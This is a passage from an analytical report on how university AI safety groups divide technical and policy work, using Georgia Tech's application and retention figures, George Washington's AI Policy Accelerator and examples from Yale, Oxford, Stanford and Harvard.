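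Nottingham's governance stream has its own leader, which makes it a governance arm and gives somebody a clear reason to defend policy work when the group is short of time. But the stream also depends on that one person, and it could disappear when they graduate even if plenty of students still want it. A group could combine the designs, for example by having two stream leaders jointly teach a core course.

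### Georgia Tech's two courses in 2025–26

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative has published much more detailed numbers than any of these groups. It took separate applications for its technical and policy fellowships, so its arrangement is closest to Harvard's. The table shows how many people applied and how many it accepted. The fall acceptance figures are approximate.

| | Fall technical | Fall policy | Spring technical | Spring policy |
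| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Undergraduates | 18 of 67 | 5 of 19 | 38 of 50 | 9 of 15 |
| Master's students | 18 of 34 | 5 of 29 | 22 of 29 | 7 of 7 |
| PhD students | 9 of 20 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 2 |
| Non-students | 13 of 29 | 9 of 38 | 2 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Total | 58 of 150 | 22 of 94 | 68 of 88 | 21 of 27 |
| Places in person / online | 28 / 30 | 5 / 17 | 50 / 18 | 11 / 10 |

The policy course received about 39% of all applications in fall and 23% in spring, but its share of places changed much less, from about 28% to 24%. It was therefore harder to get into in fall, when the group accepted 23% of policy applicants and 39% of technical applicants. In spring the group accepted a little over three quarters of applicants to each course.

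The drop in policy's share of applications came mainly from older applicants and does not show that undergraduates lost interest. Policy drew 22% of undergraduate applications in fall and 23% in spring. Non-students made up 40% of policy applicants in fall, but their number fell from 38 to three by spring. Policy applications from master's students fell from 29 to seven.

The organisers don't explain why the number of older applicants fell so much. The group offered more of its places in person on campus in spring (61 of 89) than in fall (33 of 80), which may have put off people with jobs or homes elsewhere. Some decline is also normal. At the University of British Columbia, technical applications fell from 58 in the first term to 26 in the second, and *Lessons Learned from Starting an AI Safety University Group* says that other groups had seen the same thing.

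The group's totals roughly match Georgia Tech's account, although the university reports more than 70 "students" in the fellowship programme each semester. In fall the group accepted about 80 people, only 58 of them students, so the university's figure probably includes some people from outside.

### Who was still there at the end

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative gives retention as roughly 85% for policy and 50% for technical. It calls these attendance figures, but it calculated them by dividing the size of the cohorts at the end by their size at the start. Applied to the year's places, they change the balance between the tracks considerably:

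- Policy: 43 places × 85% ≈ 37 people finishing
- Technical: 126 places × 50% = 63 people finishing

The policy track had about 25% of the programme's places but about 37% of the people who finished. Its share of finishers was slightly higher than its 34% share of the year's applications.

This calculation is rough. The group gives only one approximate retention rate per track, without separate figures for each term or for online cohorts, and some of the people it accepted may never have attended a first session. If the true retention rates were 75% for policy and 60% for technical, policy would have about 30% of the finishers. At 90% and 45%, it would have about 41%. Whatever the exact rates, policy's share grows between acceptance and the final week as long as its retention is better.

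### Why the policy course kept more people

The governance fellowships at Harvard and MIT in fall 2022 also retained far more of their members than the technical course did. Those fellowships were very small, but two cases with the same pattern make chance a less likely explanation. Policy courses do not always retain more of their members, though. Only five of the twelve people who signed up for Robins's policy writing fellowship at George Washington finished it, or about 42%.

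Georgia Tech's policy track kept a larger share of its participants than the technical track, even though about 63% of its places were online, compared with 38% of the technical ones. The organisers say that engagement seems easier to maintain in person, so online attendance can't explain the gap.

The age of the participants explains at most part of the gap. Non-students took 28% of the policy places and only 12% of the technical ones, and they may well have been more committed than undergraduates with exams. But even if every non-student had finished and every student had dropped out, policy would have kept 28% of its people and the technical course 12%, a gap of 16 percentage points. No other assumption about how retention varies by level of study gives a larger gap. The reported gap is 35 points, so most of it must come from something else.

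Selection is a more plausible explanation for the retention gap, at least for fall, when Georgia Tech's policy course accepted fewer than one applicant in four and could choose people who seemed likely to stay. *AI Safety University Organizing*, a 2024 summary of the views of organisers from 13 groups, reports a vote of nine to two for accepting fewer than half of the applicants to an introductory fellowship. Organisers also thought that an application taking at least 15 minutes would screen out people likely to drop out. In spring, though, Georgia Tech's two courses were equally easy to get into. If selection were the main cause, the gap should have been wide in fall and small in spring. The group could check this by publishing retention for each term.

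Cohort size is harder to assess because it may be a result of dropout as well as a cause. The organisers think five or six people is the best size for a discussion. To reach that size, they suggest starting with 10 to 12 people in a technical cohort and six to eight in a policy one. Half of 10 to 12 is five or six, and 85% of six to eight is about five to seven, so they seem to have chosen the starting sizes to allow for the dropout they already expect. A bigger cohort might still increase dropout, since it is easier to skip a meeting of 12 people than one of six. The organisers don't give the actual starting sizes for 2025–26, so this is hard to test.

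The remaining explanation is difficulty, which the organisers seem to take seriously. They are changing the curriculum to spend more time on strategy and the reasons for working on AI safety, and less on technical problems and papers. They also report that many fellows stopped doing the readings, and are considering having fellows read during longer sessions again. The 2024 organisers had favoured reading in session by nine votes to two. An explanation based on workload also fits Robins's writing fellowship, whose members had to research and write a policy memo between meetings and often arrived without having done the work.

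But a hard course can still keep its participants. Lucy and Josh describe a machine learning course at UBC that met from five to nine on Thursday evenings for seven weeks and had little dropout. The doctoral student who led it attributed this mostly to luck, and thought providing dinner was probably the most important thing the group had done. Participants could also arrive late or leave early. UBC's introductory technical course seems to have kept people fairly well too, since 22 answered a survey after the first session and 16 after the last. Its founders suspected free meals mattered more at UBC because few other clubs there offer them.

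Difficulty is therefore a reasonable but unproven explanation at Georgia Tech. The group plans to alter the curriculum, favour in-person cohorts, add a coffee-shop outing between the second and third sessions, and perhaps move the readings. Because it intends to make these changes all at once, nobody will know which one was responsible if technical retention improves next year.

### Does a second track take too much away from the first?

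The usual objection to a second track, made by technical-first organisers, is that it divides organisers' limited time. In fall 2025, Georgia Tech's group rejected about 92 technical applicants, and its organisers say they lost several great people because they lacked capacity. Some of the effort that went into 22 policy places might have gone into technical ones.

Georgia Tech's AI Safety Initiative draws the opposite lesson. It recommends running more fellowships if there are enough promising applicants, because it is hard to tell from an application who will turn out well. Adding a policy course doesn't appear to have forced the group to shrink its technical one, though it might otherwise have expanded the technical course further. In 2024–25, when Yixiong and Parv described only a technical introductory fellowship, the group received over 160 applications and ran 16 cohorts of six to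 eight people, or about 96 to 128 places. In 2025–26, it received 238 technical applications and offered 126 technical places, plus 43 policy places.

The organisers saved effort elsewhere. They found that only two of the roughly 40 participants in their self-study groups for technical skills still worked with them, so they replaced the groups with workshops of two or three hours. They also cut back on social events without a specific purpose. A group that feels overstretched can drop its least effective activity, which won't necessarily be the policy course.

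### Whether policy becomes an afterthought

A second worry is that if most organisers are technical, they may offer policy students a track just to say they have one, and neglect it when they are busy. UBC's group came close to this in its first year. It accepted 32 people into its technical course in the first term, but it had nobody to lead a governance course, so it held a weekly drop-in policy reading group instead. About five people came each time. The facilitators spent two to four hours a week choosing readings and planning sessions, which is a lot of preparation for five people. The founders recommend a course that requires more commitment to groups that can manage it.

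Something similar happened at Oxford in 2026. In *Apply for ARBOx4* (2026), OAISI announced that its two-week summer bootcamp might, for the first time, have a generalist stream alongside the technical one. The group said it thought non-research careers in AI safety were probably underrated, but warned that it might cancel the stream if too few suitable people applied. It later dropped the generalist stream, without giving a reason, and kept the technical one. The generalist stream's planned topics included forecasting, communicating risk and judging grant proposals, so it was not a policy course. But it illustrates how a new programme can be easier to give up than one that has already run three times.

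At Georgia Tech the evidence is mixed. The policy course ran in both terms, retained its participants, and had its own syllabus. The group also helped organise a policy trip to Washington. But in fall, policy applicants were much less likely to get a place than technical applicants, partly because so many came from outside the university. Even among students, the group accepted 23% of policy applicants and 37% of technical ones. Undergraduates had about the same chance in either course, a little over one in four. The large difference was among master's students. The technical course accepted 18 of 34, and the policy course accepted 5 of 29.

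The group may have judged the technical applicants stronger or had too few people to lead policy cohorts. It says only that it lacked capacity, not in which track. In spring, when fewer people applied, every master's student who wanted a policy place got one.

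## The case for a group devoted to policy

A group that does only policy cannot treat it as an afterthought, because it has no technical track competing for facilitators and places, and students don't join it to learn interpretability. Robins had other reasons for founding the AI Policy Accelerator at George Washington University (GW): the American government has too few people who understand AI, students with no technical training may assume that AI safety has nothing for them, and a nonpartisan careers group could reach people who have never met the arguments about catastrophic risk or who reject them.

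### Whether the government needs these students

Federal agencies are short of AI expertise. GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, asked officials at five agencies about buying AI systems, and officials at all five said limited access to experts was a problem. One team at the Department of Veterans Affairs struggled to decide how to judge vendors' proposals because it lacked technical knowledge. Will (2026), in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*, reported in October that an IT official at the Department of Agriculture thought staff cuts had made human oversight of AI systems unworkable.

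However, agencies can be short of experts and still not be hiring. GAO's *Federal Agency Workforce Changes* (2026) reports that nearly 378,000 federal employees left in 2025 and only about 127,000 joined. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (April 2026) found only 160 full-time federal jobs advertised since the start of 2025 that explicitly required AI expertise. The experts GAO's interviewees wanted were also mainly data scientists, software engineers and cybersecurity specialists, whom a deliberately non-technical student group is badly placed to produce.

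The prospects may be better in Congress and at think tanks. Harvard career services' *AI Innovation and Security Policy Workshop* (2026) advertises a careers event that requires no policy experience. The previous year's attendees now work at, or have ties to, the White House science office, a House committee and several think tanks. But past participants included engineers and doctoral students in machine learning, so their success is weak evidence of a politics undergraduate's chances. A careers group can at least explain how to apply. Brookings lists the need for insider knowledge of federal hiring as a barrier to recruitment, and students received advice on getting into technology policy at two of the Accelerator's three speaker events.

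Robins suspected that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, might be only two or three years away, and so was least confident that slow government careers would matter in time. But Robins argued that a few people in the right jobs can sometimes make a large difference, citing a 2025 proposal to stop American states from regulating AI for ten years, which failed in the Senate after about a dozen AI safety activists opposed it. Robins concedes that nobody can know what would have happened without them. The activists were also already active when the proposal came up, and a student who joined a club in 2026 might not be active by the time of the next proposal.

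A policy group could recruit older students. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* recommends prioritising graduate students and skilled researchers who could contribute within two or three years. GW has about 15,000 graduate students, compared with 12,000 undergraduates, and some of the graduate students presumably work in government already.

### Whether technical groups shut people out

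The evidence that non-technical students feel excluded is thin. Robins's concern was a guess about students who hadn't joined anything. Yale has a policy club particularly for students without technical backgrounds, and its mailing list had over 200 subscribers, according to Digital Watch's *Yale students explore AI through clubs and fellowships*. So there is some demand, although joining a mailing list takes little commitment.

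Harvard's AISST is a mixed group that has attracted law and politics students, so mixed groups don't always exclude them. Policy applicants can still struggle to get places in a mixed group, as they did at Georgia Tech in fall 2025, but the group can fix that by offering more policy places. The risk of excluding policy students is a good reason to offer a policy course that assumes no knowledge of machine learning, but a weaker reason to run that course through a separate organisation.

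### How the Accelerator worked

The Accelerator had two programmes. The first was a series of open events meant to reach as many students as possible, with free food and no commitment. Robins and about five other organisers ran an introduction to AI policy and a workshop on the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, which was then in the news. They also held talks and socials and arranged a visit to a federal agency.

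The second was a writing fellowship for the most committed members. Fellows signed up for eight weekly 90-minute workshops and a presentation at the end of the semester. For the first couple of weeks, Robins mostly lectured on what was happening in AI policy. After that, fellows were meant to research a topic of their choice between meetings, then bring in their drafts and comment on each other's. The goal was for each to finish with a policy memo good enough for a think tank to publish.

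Members didn't have to hold any particular view about AI. Robins believes that AI could cause human extinction, but the Accelerator welcomed people who thought artificial general intelligence was impossible, or who disagreed with everything the AI safety community had published. Robins reasoned that most people don't accept the strongest claims about AI risk, but many accept milder ones, such as that AI is becoming powerful and the government needs competent people to oversee it. Robins considered it a bonus if members came to worry about extinction along the way.

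Basing the group in the Alexander Hamilton Society suited this approach. GW's chapter is the largest international affairs club on campus, so Robins could advertise to hundreds of politically minded students who had probably never looked for an AI safety group. The chapter gained another committed organiser and more events. Its politics probably also affected who came. The Alexander Hamilton Society says its founders set it up in 2010 to confront failures of American foreign, economic and security policy "at their source: American universities". It promotes strong American leadership in the world, and students who dislike that outlook might not have read its newsletter.

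### What one semester produced

Robins had privately written down targets at the start of the semester, which makes the results more informative than a list chosen afterwards.

| Target | Result |
| --- | --- |
| At least 20 active members | About a dozen regulars; about 50 people came to something |
| At least 4 major events | 5 |
| At least 4 members with roles in technology policy or at think tanks | 3, with 3 more waiting to hear |
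| At least 5 members with published papers | 5 |

Robins counted the membership as a partial success, the roles as a probable success, and the publications and events as successes. His verdict on the publications is a little generous, because they appear to be the memos of the five people who finished the writing fellowship, out of twelve who began it. The Accelerator published the memos on its own new Substack, so no outside editor had to accept them. The fifth event was a student conference in Washington that Robins organised with seven students, most or all of them from other universities.

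In an exit survey, members gave the group an average of 8.7 out of 10 overall, 8.3 for how much they had learned about AI policy and 7.1 for help with their careers. Those who would be on campus the next semester rated their planned involvement at 4.3 out of 5. Robins doesn't say how many people answered, and admits that current members are a very biased sample because they are the ones who liked the group. Roughly three-quarters of the people who came to at least one event never became regulars. Some of them may have been busy, but anyone who thought the Accelerator was a waste of time is probably also among them and missing from the survey.

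The most important result is Robins's estimate that at least three members are now heading for careers in AI safety or AI policy and would not have been otherwise. Robins felt "pretty confident" about this, but accepted that some talented members would have done well without the group. The estimate has no comparison group and comes from the person who put the most into the project, though three is a modest claim for a club with a dozen regulars.

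It also allows a rough estimate of the organiser time spent per changed career. Robins worked 15 hours a week and the other organisers about five each, for a total of around 40. Over a 13-week semester that comes to about 520 hours, or a little over 170 for each changed career. If the true number of changed careers were one, the figure would be 520. A second semester would probably take less time, because the slides already exist and Robins thought AI agents could take over more of the administration.

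### Everyday issues or catastrophic risk

Robins had two main criticisms of what members learned. The first was that most memos dealt with everyday issues, such as how to regulate deepfakes or mental health chatbots, or how to use AI to raise short-term economic growth. Robins thought these subjects worthwhile but mostly beside the point. Even the two memos Robins considered best, on San Francisco's ban on AI rent pricing and on using language models to improve forecasting by American intelligence agencies, were not about catastrophic risk.

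The club let fellows choose their own subjects and deliberately avoided telling them what mattered most, and they chose what was already in the news or close to their interests. A focus on policy doesn't by itself lead to these choices. Harvard's policy course concentrates on severe risks, and the Georgetown AI Association, a few miles from GW, concentrates on policy and says openly that its purpose is to reduce the risks of advanced AI, including cyberattacks and biological weapons.

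Whether the memos failed depends on the group's purpose. If it aims to supply government with people who know something about AI, everyday subjects are a sensible place to begin, because lawmakers ask about them. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Min's website, describes a congressional roundtable that April at which members of both parties shared their fears. A South Carolina Republican asked whether it should be illegal to make pornographic images with someone's likeness, and a Virginia Democrat worried about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots. The discussion also turned to existential fears. A graduate who had written a memo on deepfakes could have helped in that discussion immediately, and would have heard about the larger worries too.

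There is also a political argument for breadth. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* suggests that a technical community focused on existential risk began warning about AI before it had built a coalition with broad appeal. Protests with carefully hedged demands about future superintelligence have limited appeal, and a club that starts by discussing chatbots and jobs could reach far more people.

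Robins had hoped that breadth would lead some members to the larger questions, but by May thought that many still didn't see the big picture. One semester is a short trial, and Robins didn't test anyone's views before and after. It is still evidence that people who come for everyday issues don't move on to catastrophic risk just because the organiser cares about it, and that somebody has to teach them about it.

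Robins now recommends that future organisers give superintelligence and existential risk much more attention, so that every member understands the arguments, without requiring anyone to agree. This seems the right compromise. It would take perhaps two sessions, and it is more candid than hoping members will pick up the organiser's main concern by accident. It might put some people off, but Harvard's course on severe risks has had more applicants than places. Those applicants may already have known what they were applying for, however.

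### Members who could not explain the basics

The second criticism was that most members finished the semester unable to explain basic technical terms. Robins's list included tokens, GPUs, the transformer (the kind of neural network behind today's language models), and the difference between the computing power used to train a model and the power used to run it. That difference matters for policy because a law that applies only to models trained with at least a certain amount of computing power could miss a model that gets its abilities from long reasoning when it is used.

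The group probably had this problem partly because it covered only policy and had no technical track to borrow a teacher from. But it could have copied the introductory sessions on neural networks from the policy courses at Harvard and Berkeley. The Accelerator's format contributed at least as much to the problem. Most members came to single events, which had to make sense to newcomers and so couldn't build on earlier ones. Only the writing fellows met often enough to learn a vocabulary, and they had trouble attending.

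Robins wasn't sure what the proposed joint events with computer scientists should look like. Robins also proposed replacing the writing fellowship with a reading group and helping with memos only when a member wants to write one, which may be a better opportunity. A reading group has a syllabus, so it could spend its first two weeks on how models work and another two on catastrophic risk. This would address both criticisms more reliably than a guest lecture.

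Reading groups also have problems, such as the low attendance at the University of British Columbia's. Members who want to write could respond to a government's request for public comment, as policy think tanks spend much of their time doing. *The Short Timelines Strategy for AI Safety University Groups* advises students to treat a response as a research project on one to three narrow questions and to look for a professor to supervise it. Students would have a fixed deadline and a real reader, which might have helped the Accelerator's fellows, many of whom procrastinated.

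### Why stay nonpartisan?

Robins made the Accelerator nonpartisan because both parties need capable people who understand AI. It could invite partisan speakers, but after hosting a Democrat it was supposed to look for a Republican, and vice versa. As Brookings points out, the Trump and Biden administrations both set out to hire more people with AI skills, so a group tied to one party would cut its members off from about half the jobs they might want over a career.

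*AI Safety Can't Afford a Second Cause* makes a similar argument for the whole field. It warns that people are beginning to associate AI safety with the left while Republicans hold power, and that Republican support will matter even if the party loses the next election. It recommends that safety organisations take no position on other issues, make no endorsements except perhaps on AI safety itself, and cultivate champions on both sides.

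Some people in the field think this gives up too much. One reader, replying to *AI Safety Can’t Afford a Second Cause*, pointed to left-wing writers who already fear that AI will kill everyone. The reader thought it a serious mistake to court the right, which is more interested in industry and war, instead of allying with the left, which at least cares about the harms AI is doing now. *Politics is an EA blindspot* argues that if people in the effective altruism movement avoid political subjects in public, they neglect research that depends on understanding politics and end up with a poor picture of the US government, which may be the most consequential actor.

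The second objection is a good one, but a student group can avoid the problem by refusing to back a party. It can still discuss politics in detail, as the Accelerator did when it held a workshop on a dispute between an AI company and the Pentagon. The first objection matters more to a campaign, which has to choose its allies, than to a club that teaches people and helps them find work.

Another possibility is to have separate groups for left and right. *The current AI strategic landscape* describes a movement in which people on each side work on what they honestly believe and support one another without pretending to share a politics. The right already has something like this in the Foundation for American Innovation's fellowship for conservatives in Washington, whose topics include energy dominance, competition with China and the effect of AI on children and the family. Such a fellowship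 can probably persuade conservatives better than a neutral club can. But a campus group with a dozen regular members is too small to split in two, and undergraduates who haven't settled their politics would have to choose a side before they had learned much about AI.

The Accelerator's connections leaned to the right. One of its host society's founders and its only policy lecturer came from the American Enterprise Institute, a centre-right think tank, and Robins's mentor worked at the Foundation for American Innovation. The society had nevertheless described itself as independent and nonpartisan, according to The Eagle's *AU students launch Alexander Hamilton Society chapter to promote non-partisan policy discussion* (2018). These contacts were useful under a Republican administration, and they also correct the impression that AI safety belongs to the left. A nonpartisan group would eventually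 need contacts on the left too, but one semester with three speaker events was hardly long enough to find them.

### Other policy groups, and the Accelerator's future

No other policy-only group seems to have published results as detailed as Robins's. The Georgetown AI Association comes closest to the Accelerator in subject and location, though it also helps students find careers in technical research. It displays the logos of places where members have worked, including the State Department, the Senate and the research institute RAND, but does not say how many members it has had or what they did before joining. It did not run its eight-week policy fellowship in fall 2025 but planned to resume it in spring 2026.

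The HKS AI & Tech Policy Caucus at Harvard's school of government calls itself the school's largest student organisation and lists 22 people on its 2026–27 team. At the London School of Economics, a society for AI law and governance won a prize for best new initiative or event, according to LSESU's *SU Awards Photos 2026* (2026). Both groups are evidently popular, but neither fact shows whether anyone changed career. GW has a second group, an AI Forum that a law student started to discuss issues such as liability and intellectual property (GW Law, 2026). The Forum could supply facilitators for the Accelerator or compete with it for students.

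The Caucus's large team would protect it if a few leaders left. The Accelerator had about six organisers, and three of the main ones, including Robins, were leaving GW after the group's first semester. Robins had chosen a successor from the team and planned to work with her over the summer so that recruiting could begin before term, avoiding a repeat of the month lost in the spring. Neither of them appears to have published an account of how the group did in autumn 2026. Robins had written that if the Accelerator died shortly after its founder graduated, starting it would probably not have been worth the effort.

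## Whether governance arms have split off

George Washington University had no student group focused on AI before January 2026, according to *Reflections on Building an AI Policy Student Group*, so Robins did not split the Accelerator off from a technical group. No confirmed case is known at any university of a governance arm leaving a technical AI safety group to become independent. One may well exist, because many groups have never published an account of how they began, and few people outside a campus would notice a dozen students leaving one club to start another.

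Until recently there were also few arms that could leave. When an organiser tallied the field in 2022 for *AI Safety University Groups*, just a handful of groups taught any governance. Since then students have set up policy work in four ways:

| Arrangement | Where |
| --- | --- |
| Policy arm or track inside an AI safety group | Harvard (AISST), Columbia, Nottingham, Georgia Tech |
| Spin-off | Stanford (2022) and Oxford (2024), though neither was a governance arm |
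| Policy group founded separately | Yale (2023), George Washington (2026) |
| Policy club in a professional school | Harvard's schools of law and government |

Some groups, including Northwestern's, have both subjects in their names. The George Mason University AI Safety and Governance Club lists 23 members and six officers. A club that small could hardly split, since each half would have about a dozen members and need its own officers.

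### Yale's three clubs

Yale's policy club predates its alignment group, so it can't have split off from that group. The Yale Artificial Intelligence Policy Initiative (YAIPI) dates from 2023, and Yale Artificial Intelligence Alignment (YAIA), which concentrates on long-term risks, dates from about a year later, according to Yale Daily News' *AI student groups grow amid debates spanning clubs and classrooms*.

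The Yale Artificial Intelligence Association (AIA), a club for technical projects, is harder to rule out as the group YAIPI split from, because it existed in some form before new leaders rebuilt it in summer 2025. But Yale Daily News reports no such split. In autumn 2025, YAIPI's president, Sydney Simpson, told the paper that the two clubs were only beginning to explore working together, which suggests that YAIPI did not come out of AIA.

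In autumn 2025 YAIPI admitted more than 40 students to its six-week policy fellowship, and YAIA admitted 25 to its eight-week safety fellowship. Policy had over 60% of the places, but the gap is smaller in student-weeks, roughly 240 to 200, because the safety fellowship is longer. At Georgia Tech, by contrast, the technical track offered about three times as many places as the policy track in 2025–26.

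The Yale case shows that a policy club can fill a sizeable course without a technical group behind it. It is unclear whether Yale students prefer policy, because YAIA received far more applications than it had places and YAIPI's number of applicants is unknown. YAIA's course also covers the general literature on safety and catastrophic risk, so it is not a purely technical counterpart to the policy course.

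YAIPI still wanted technical help. Simpson hoped to run a joint project with AIA, whose members build things, that autumn or the following term, to combine "our policy knowledge with their technical skillset". YAIA was not the planned partner, though its subject is closer to YAIPI's.

### Oxford and Stanford

In summer 2024 the safety and governance team of OxAI, a student society for AI in general, left to form the Oxford AI Safety Initiative (OAISI). This split didn't separate policy from technical work. OAISI's stated reason is that Oxford would benefit from an organisation devoted specifically to AI safety research and education. In an older version of its statement, OAISI also said that the need was greatest among undergraduates.

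The Oxford team kept both technical safety and governance when it left, and later taught them in one fellowship with a shared first half. The split was between people working on catastrophic risk and people with a broader interest in AI. That seems a more natural division than one between technical work and governance, since a governance student and an interpretability student who both worry about catastrophe have a common purpose, which someone who wants to build an app may not share.

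Stanford's split also came from a difference in purpose. In spring 2022 the organisers of its effective altruism club set up a separate group for alignment and planned to move most of their AI activities into it. Mukobi reports that some members had felt the club was just about AI alignment and had no room for other causes. Many more members were also convinced that AI mattered than felt able to do anything about it, and a dedicated group could try to close that gap. This was a spin-off of the technical side and involved no governance arm.

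Policy groups at Stanford have formed separately from Stanford AI Alignment. The Stanford AI Clinic, a student group that studied AI policy and advised researchers and developers, now appears only in the *Archive* on the website of Stanford ACM, a computing society. Stanford Critical AI, whose members include faculty and students, studies how AI affects power, ethics and governance. It launched in March 2026 with a grant from a university ethics centre. Neither group describes itself as a former part of Stanford AI Alignment.

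### Harvard's law and policy students

The dates don't fit a split even at Harvard, the most likely place to find one because it has a large AI safety group with a policy course and two separate student bodies for AI policy. The AI Safety Student Team (AISST) was already running technical and policy fellowships side by side, according to its *2024 Summer AI Safety Intro Fellowship and Socials in Boston* (2024). The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Student Association also dates from 2024, according to its *About*. If AISST's policy arm had left to form the association, AISST would have had to rebuild its policy course or give it up, but AISST says it runs the course every semester. Some of the association's founders may have met through AISST, but shared members wouldn't make the association a spin-off.

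The origin of the AI & Tech Policy Caucus at the Kennedy School, Harvard's school of government, is less clear. Stanford Critical AI says that one of its co-founders, Sacha Alanoca, also co-founded Harvard's "AI & Tech Policy" group, presumably the Caucus, but gives no date. This is weak evidence that the Caucus was founded separately.

The Caucus covers a wider range of subjects than AISST's policy course does. About 200 people from across Harvard attended its symposium on 27 March 2026 to discuss geopolitics, governance and growth, according to Harvard Kennedy School. The organisers included the Caucus's co-chairs, Marin Furuyama and Slavina Ancheva, who said that people wrongly assume AI policy requires a technical background, as they themselves once did. Ancheva had previously worked in the European Parliament on legislation including the EU's AI Act. A student with that experience might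 learn little from an eight-week introduction to AI policy, so professional schools have a reason to start their own clubs even when a good course is available nearby.

The law association's interests are much closer to AISST's. Its 2026 events, listed by Harvard Law School, included talks on regulating the most advanced AI systems, reporting AI incidents to the government, and using tort law (the law of compensation for harm) to reduce catastrophic risk. It also hosted Nate Soares, who argues in his book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. AISST's policy course also covers liability, so a law student could study it with both groups.

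The two groups divide some of the work. The Harvard Law Artificial Intelligence Association's *Getting into AI law and policy* lists AISST's fellowship under "Start here", beside a careers guide and an offer to meet the association's leaders. Law students can therefore get a structured introduction without the association running one. Harvard Law School's *Harvard Artificial Intelligence Law and Policy Association* also lists among its events an October 2024 talk on federal AI legislation, part of a speaker series by AISST and the Berkman Klein Center. The name in that title is apparently an earlier one for the law group.

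Referrals in the other direction are harder to find. On its policy fellowship page, AISST recommends its own technical course to students interested in that side, but doesn't mention the law association or the HKS AI & Tech Policy Caucus. This may reflect what each group offers, since AISST runs the beginners' courses. The Caucus accepts events, jobs and research for its weekly newsletter, so AISST could at least advertise there.

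### Law school clubs elsewhere

Harvard's law association may not be typical of AI clubs at law schools. At least 16 American law schools had such clubs by October 2025, most of them less than about two years old, according to a Reuters report quoted by Xira. At the University of Miami, the new club's first event drew 75 students and covered the ethics of using AI in legal work, a topic mostly outside AI governance.

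Students also have a career reason to join. Williams (2025), writing for the legal news site Above the Law, calls membership an easy line on a résumé and suggests that a student who knew nothing about AI could look bad in an interview. Counting all 16 clubs as policy groups would greatly overstate how much governance teaching happens outside AI safety groups. Each club's events are a better guide to whether it is a policy group. Harvard's club counts as one on that basis, but Miami's does not, judging by the one panel for which there is evidence.

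### Where Georgetown's group came from

The Georgetown AI Association is the renamed Georgetown Responsible AI Network, according to the Beeck Center's *Student Analyst Spotlight*, an interview with a former member, Carolina Oxenstierna. It concentrates on policy but also helps students find careers in technical research. Its policy focus is therefore not evidence that a governance arm split off to form a new group.

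The network already taught policy. The Beeck Center's 2024 profile *Carolina Oxenstierna*, published when Oxenstierna was the network's vice president, describes the network as a student-led organisation "focused on AI safety". Its policy fellowship covered national security, existential risk, governance initiatives and AI ethics. The network dropped the word "responsible" from its name, but not because a policy team had split from a technical one.

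It is unclear who founded the network or when. Effective Altruism Georgetown's *Georgetown EA Fall 2022 Intro to AI Reading Group* announced a course meant to prepare students for both policy and technical work. The reading group could have been a forerunner of the network, but there is no published link between the two. If the network did grow out of the reading group, Georgetown would resemble Stanford, where AI work split off from an effective altruism club, and would still not be a case of governance splitting off from a technical group.

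### What a policy arm would gain or lose by leaving

The best reason for a governance arm to split off is to reach people who wouldn't join the parent group, as Robins hoped to do with the "AI policy" label. Stanford's experience offers some support, since members who cared about other causes felt out of place in a club that had become mostly about alignment. Policy students could feel the same way in a club full of machine learning researchers.

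A new name can also confuse people. A first-year student at Yale has to tell apart YAIA, AIA and YAIPI, and the names give little clue that one group focuses on long-term risk and another on building projects. AISST has attracted law and government students while keeping "AI Safety" in its name. A governance arm that already attracts such students has less to gain from splitting off, though it can't easily find out about those the name put off.

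University rules usually make it easier to stay within an existing group than to split off. Because the Accelerator had a host society, Robins didn't have to register with the student government or get posters approved. The University of British Columbia's group avoided the paperwork by never becoming an official club. Lucy and Josh write that this made rooms harder to book, and they advise organisers of other unofficial groups to befriend graduate students and professors who can book them.

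These rules matter less when the parent group has no official status. In March 2024 AISST was not yet a recognised student organisation, though it hoped to become one, according to Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024). A policy arm that left AISST then would have had no registration to lose, but it would have given up an office that a philanthropic donor paid for and some 60 students used.

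The money for running a policy group is easier to replace. Besides Pathfinder, a separate group can approach donors with little interest in technical AI safety. Stanford Critical AI got its grant from an ethics centre, and the Accelerator received part of its funding from its foreign-policy host. A group could realistically raise a few thousand dollars for food and travel from such sources, but probably not the rent for an office near campus.

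Leaving would also duplicate much of the work of running a group. A spin-off would start with some members and a syllabus, so it might avoid the Accelerator's slow first month, but it would still need its own mailing list, application process and future leaders. Small clubs can collapse when this work goes undone. Yale's AIA shrank to about five members after its communication and funding failed. By autumn 2025, after the reorganisation, it had about 100 active members and a mailing list of 400, which suggests that interested students had been there all along but the club had lacked people to organise them. A governance arm can collapse too, but its members would still belong to the larger group.

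If a group splits, everyday contact between technical and policy students would be the hardest loss for organisers to make up. Harvard Magazine describes AISST as a place where technical researchers can work with students more interested in policy, outside their departments. Separate groups can hold joint events or refer students to each other, as Harvard's law association does, but somebody has to keep arranging it.

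Organisers can also stay in contact across campuses. Robins met many other student organisers at a four-day Pathfinder retreat in January 2026. Robins says those meetings made possible a student conference in Washington that April, which brought together 35 students from universities across the East Coast. But a yearly retreat mostly connects organisers, and a policy student who wants to know how a model evaluation works would probably learn more from weekly dinners with a machine learning student.

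On balance, a governance arm with its own leaders and a fair share of the places has little reason to leave. The case for leaving is stronger if the parent group keeps turning away policy applicants or nobody in charge wants to run a policy course. Even then, policy students could ask for a separate name and budget inside the group before taking on the work of a new club.

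## Whether nearness to a government changes the balance

Organisers in a capital can teach policy more easily. Officials and think-tank staff can come to campus after work, members can visit an agency in an afternoon, and a student can do an internship during term without moving. A capital may also attract students who already care about politics. One would therefore expect groups in Washington, London and Brussels to lean towards policy more than groups elsewhere.

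Nearness to a government may not shift the balance toward governance programmes. A student who can work in Congress may not want to spend an evening a week discussing it with other students. Capitals have technical employers too, and some governments hire machine learning researchers.

Comparing universities within one city helps to separate these explanations. If access to officials matters most, student groups in the same city should favour the same kind of programme, because they are all about equally close to government. If the students each university attracts matter more, those groups could differ a lot.

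### What Washington gave one group

George Washington University (GW) is a good place to look for an effect because its campus is three blocks from the White House and it has a reputation in the city for sending students into government. The AI Policy Accelerator, the policy-only group Robins founded there, made good use of this in spring 2026.

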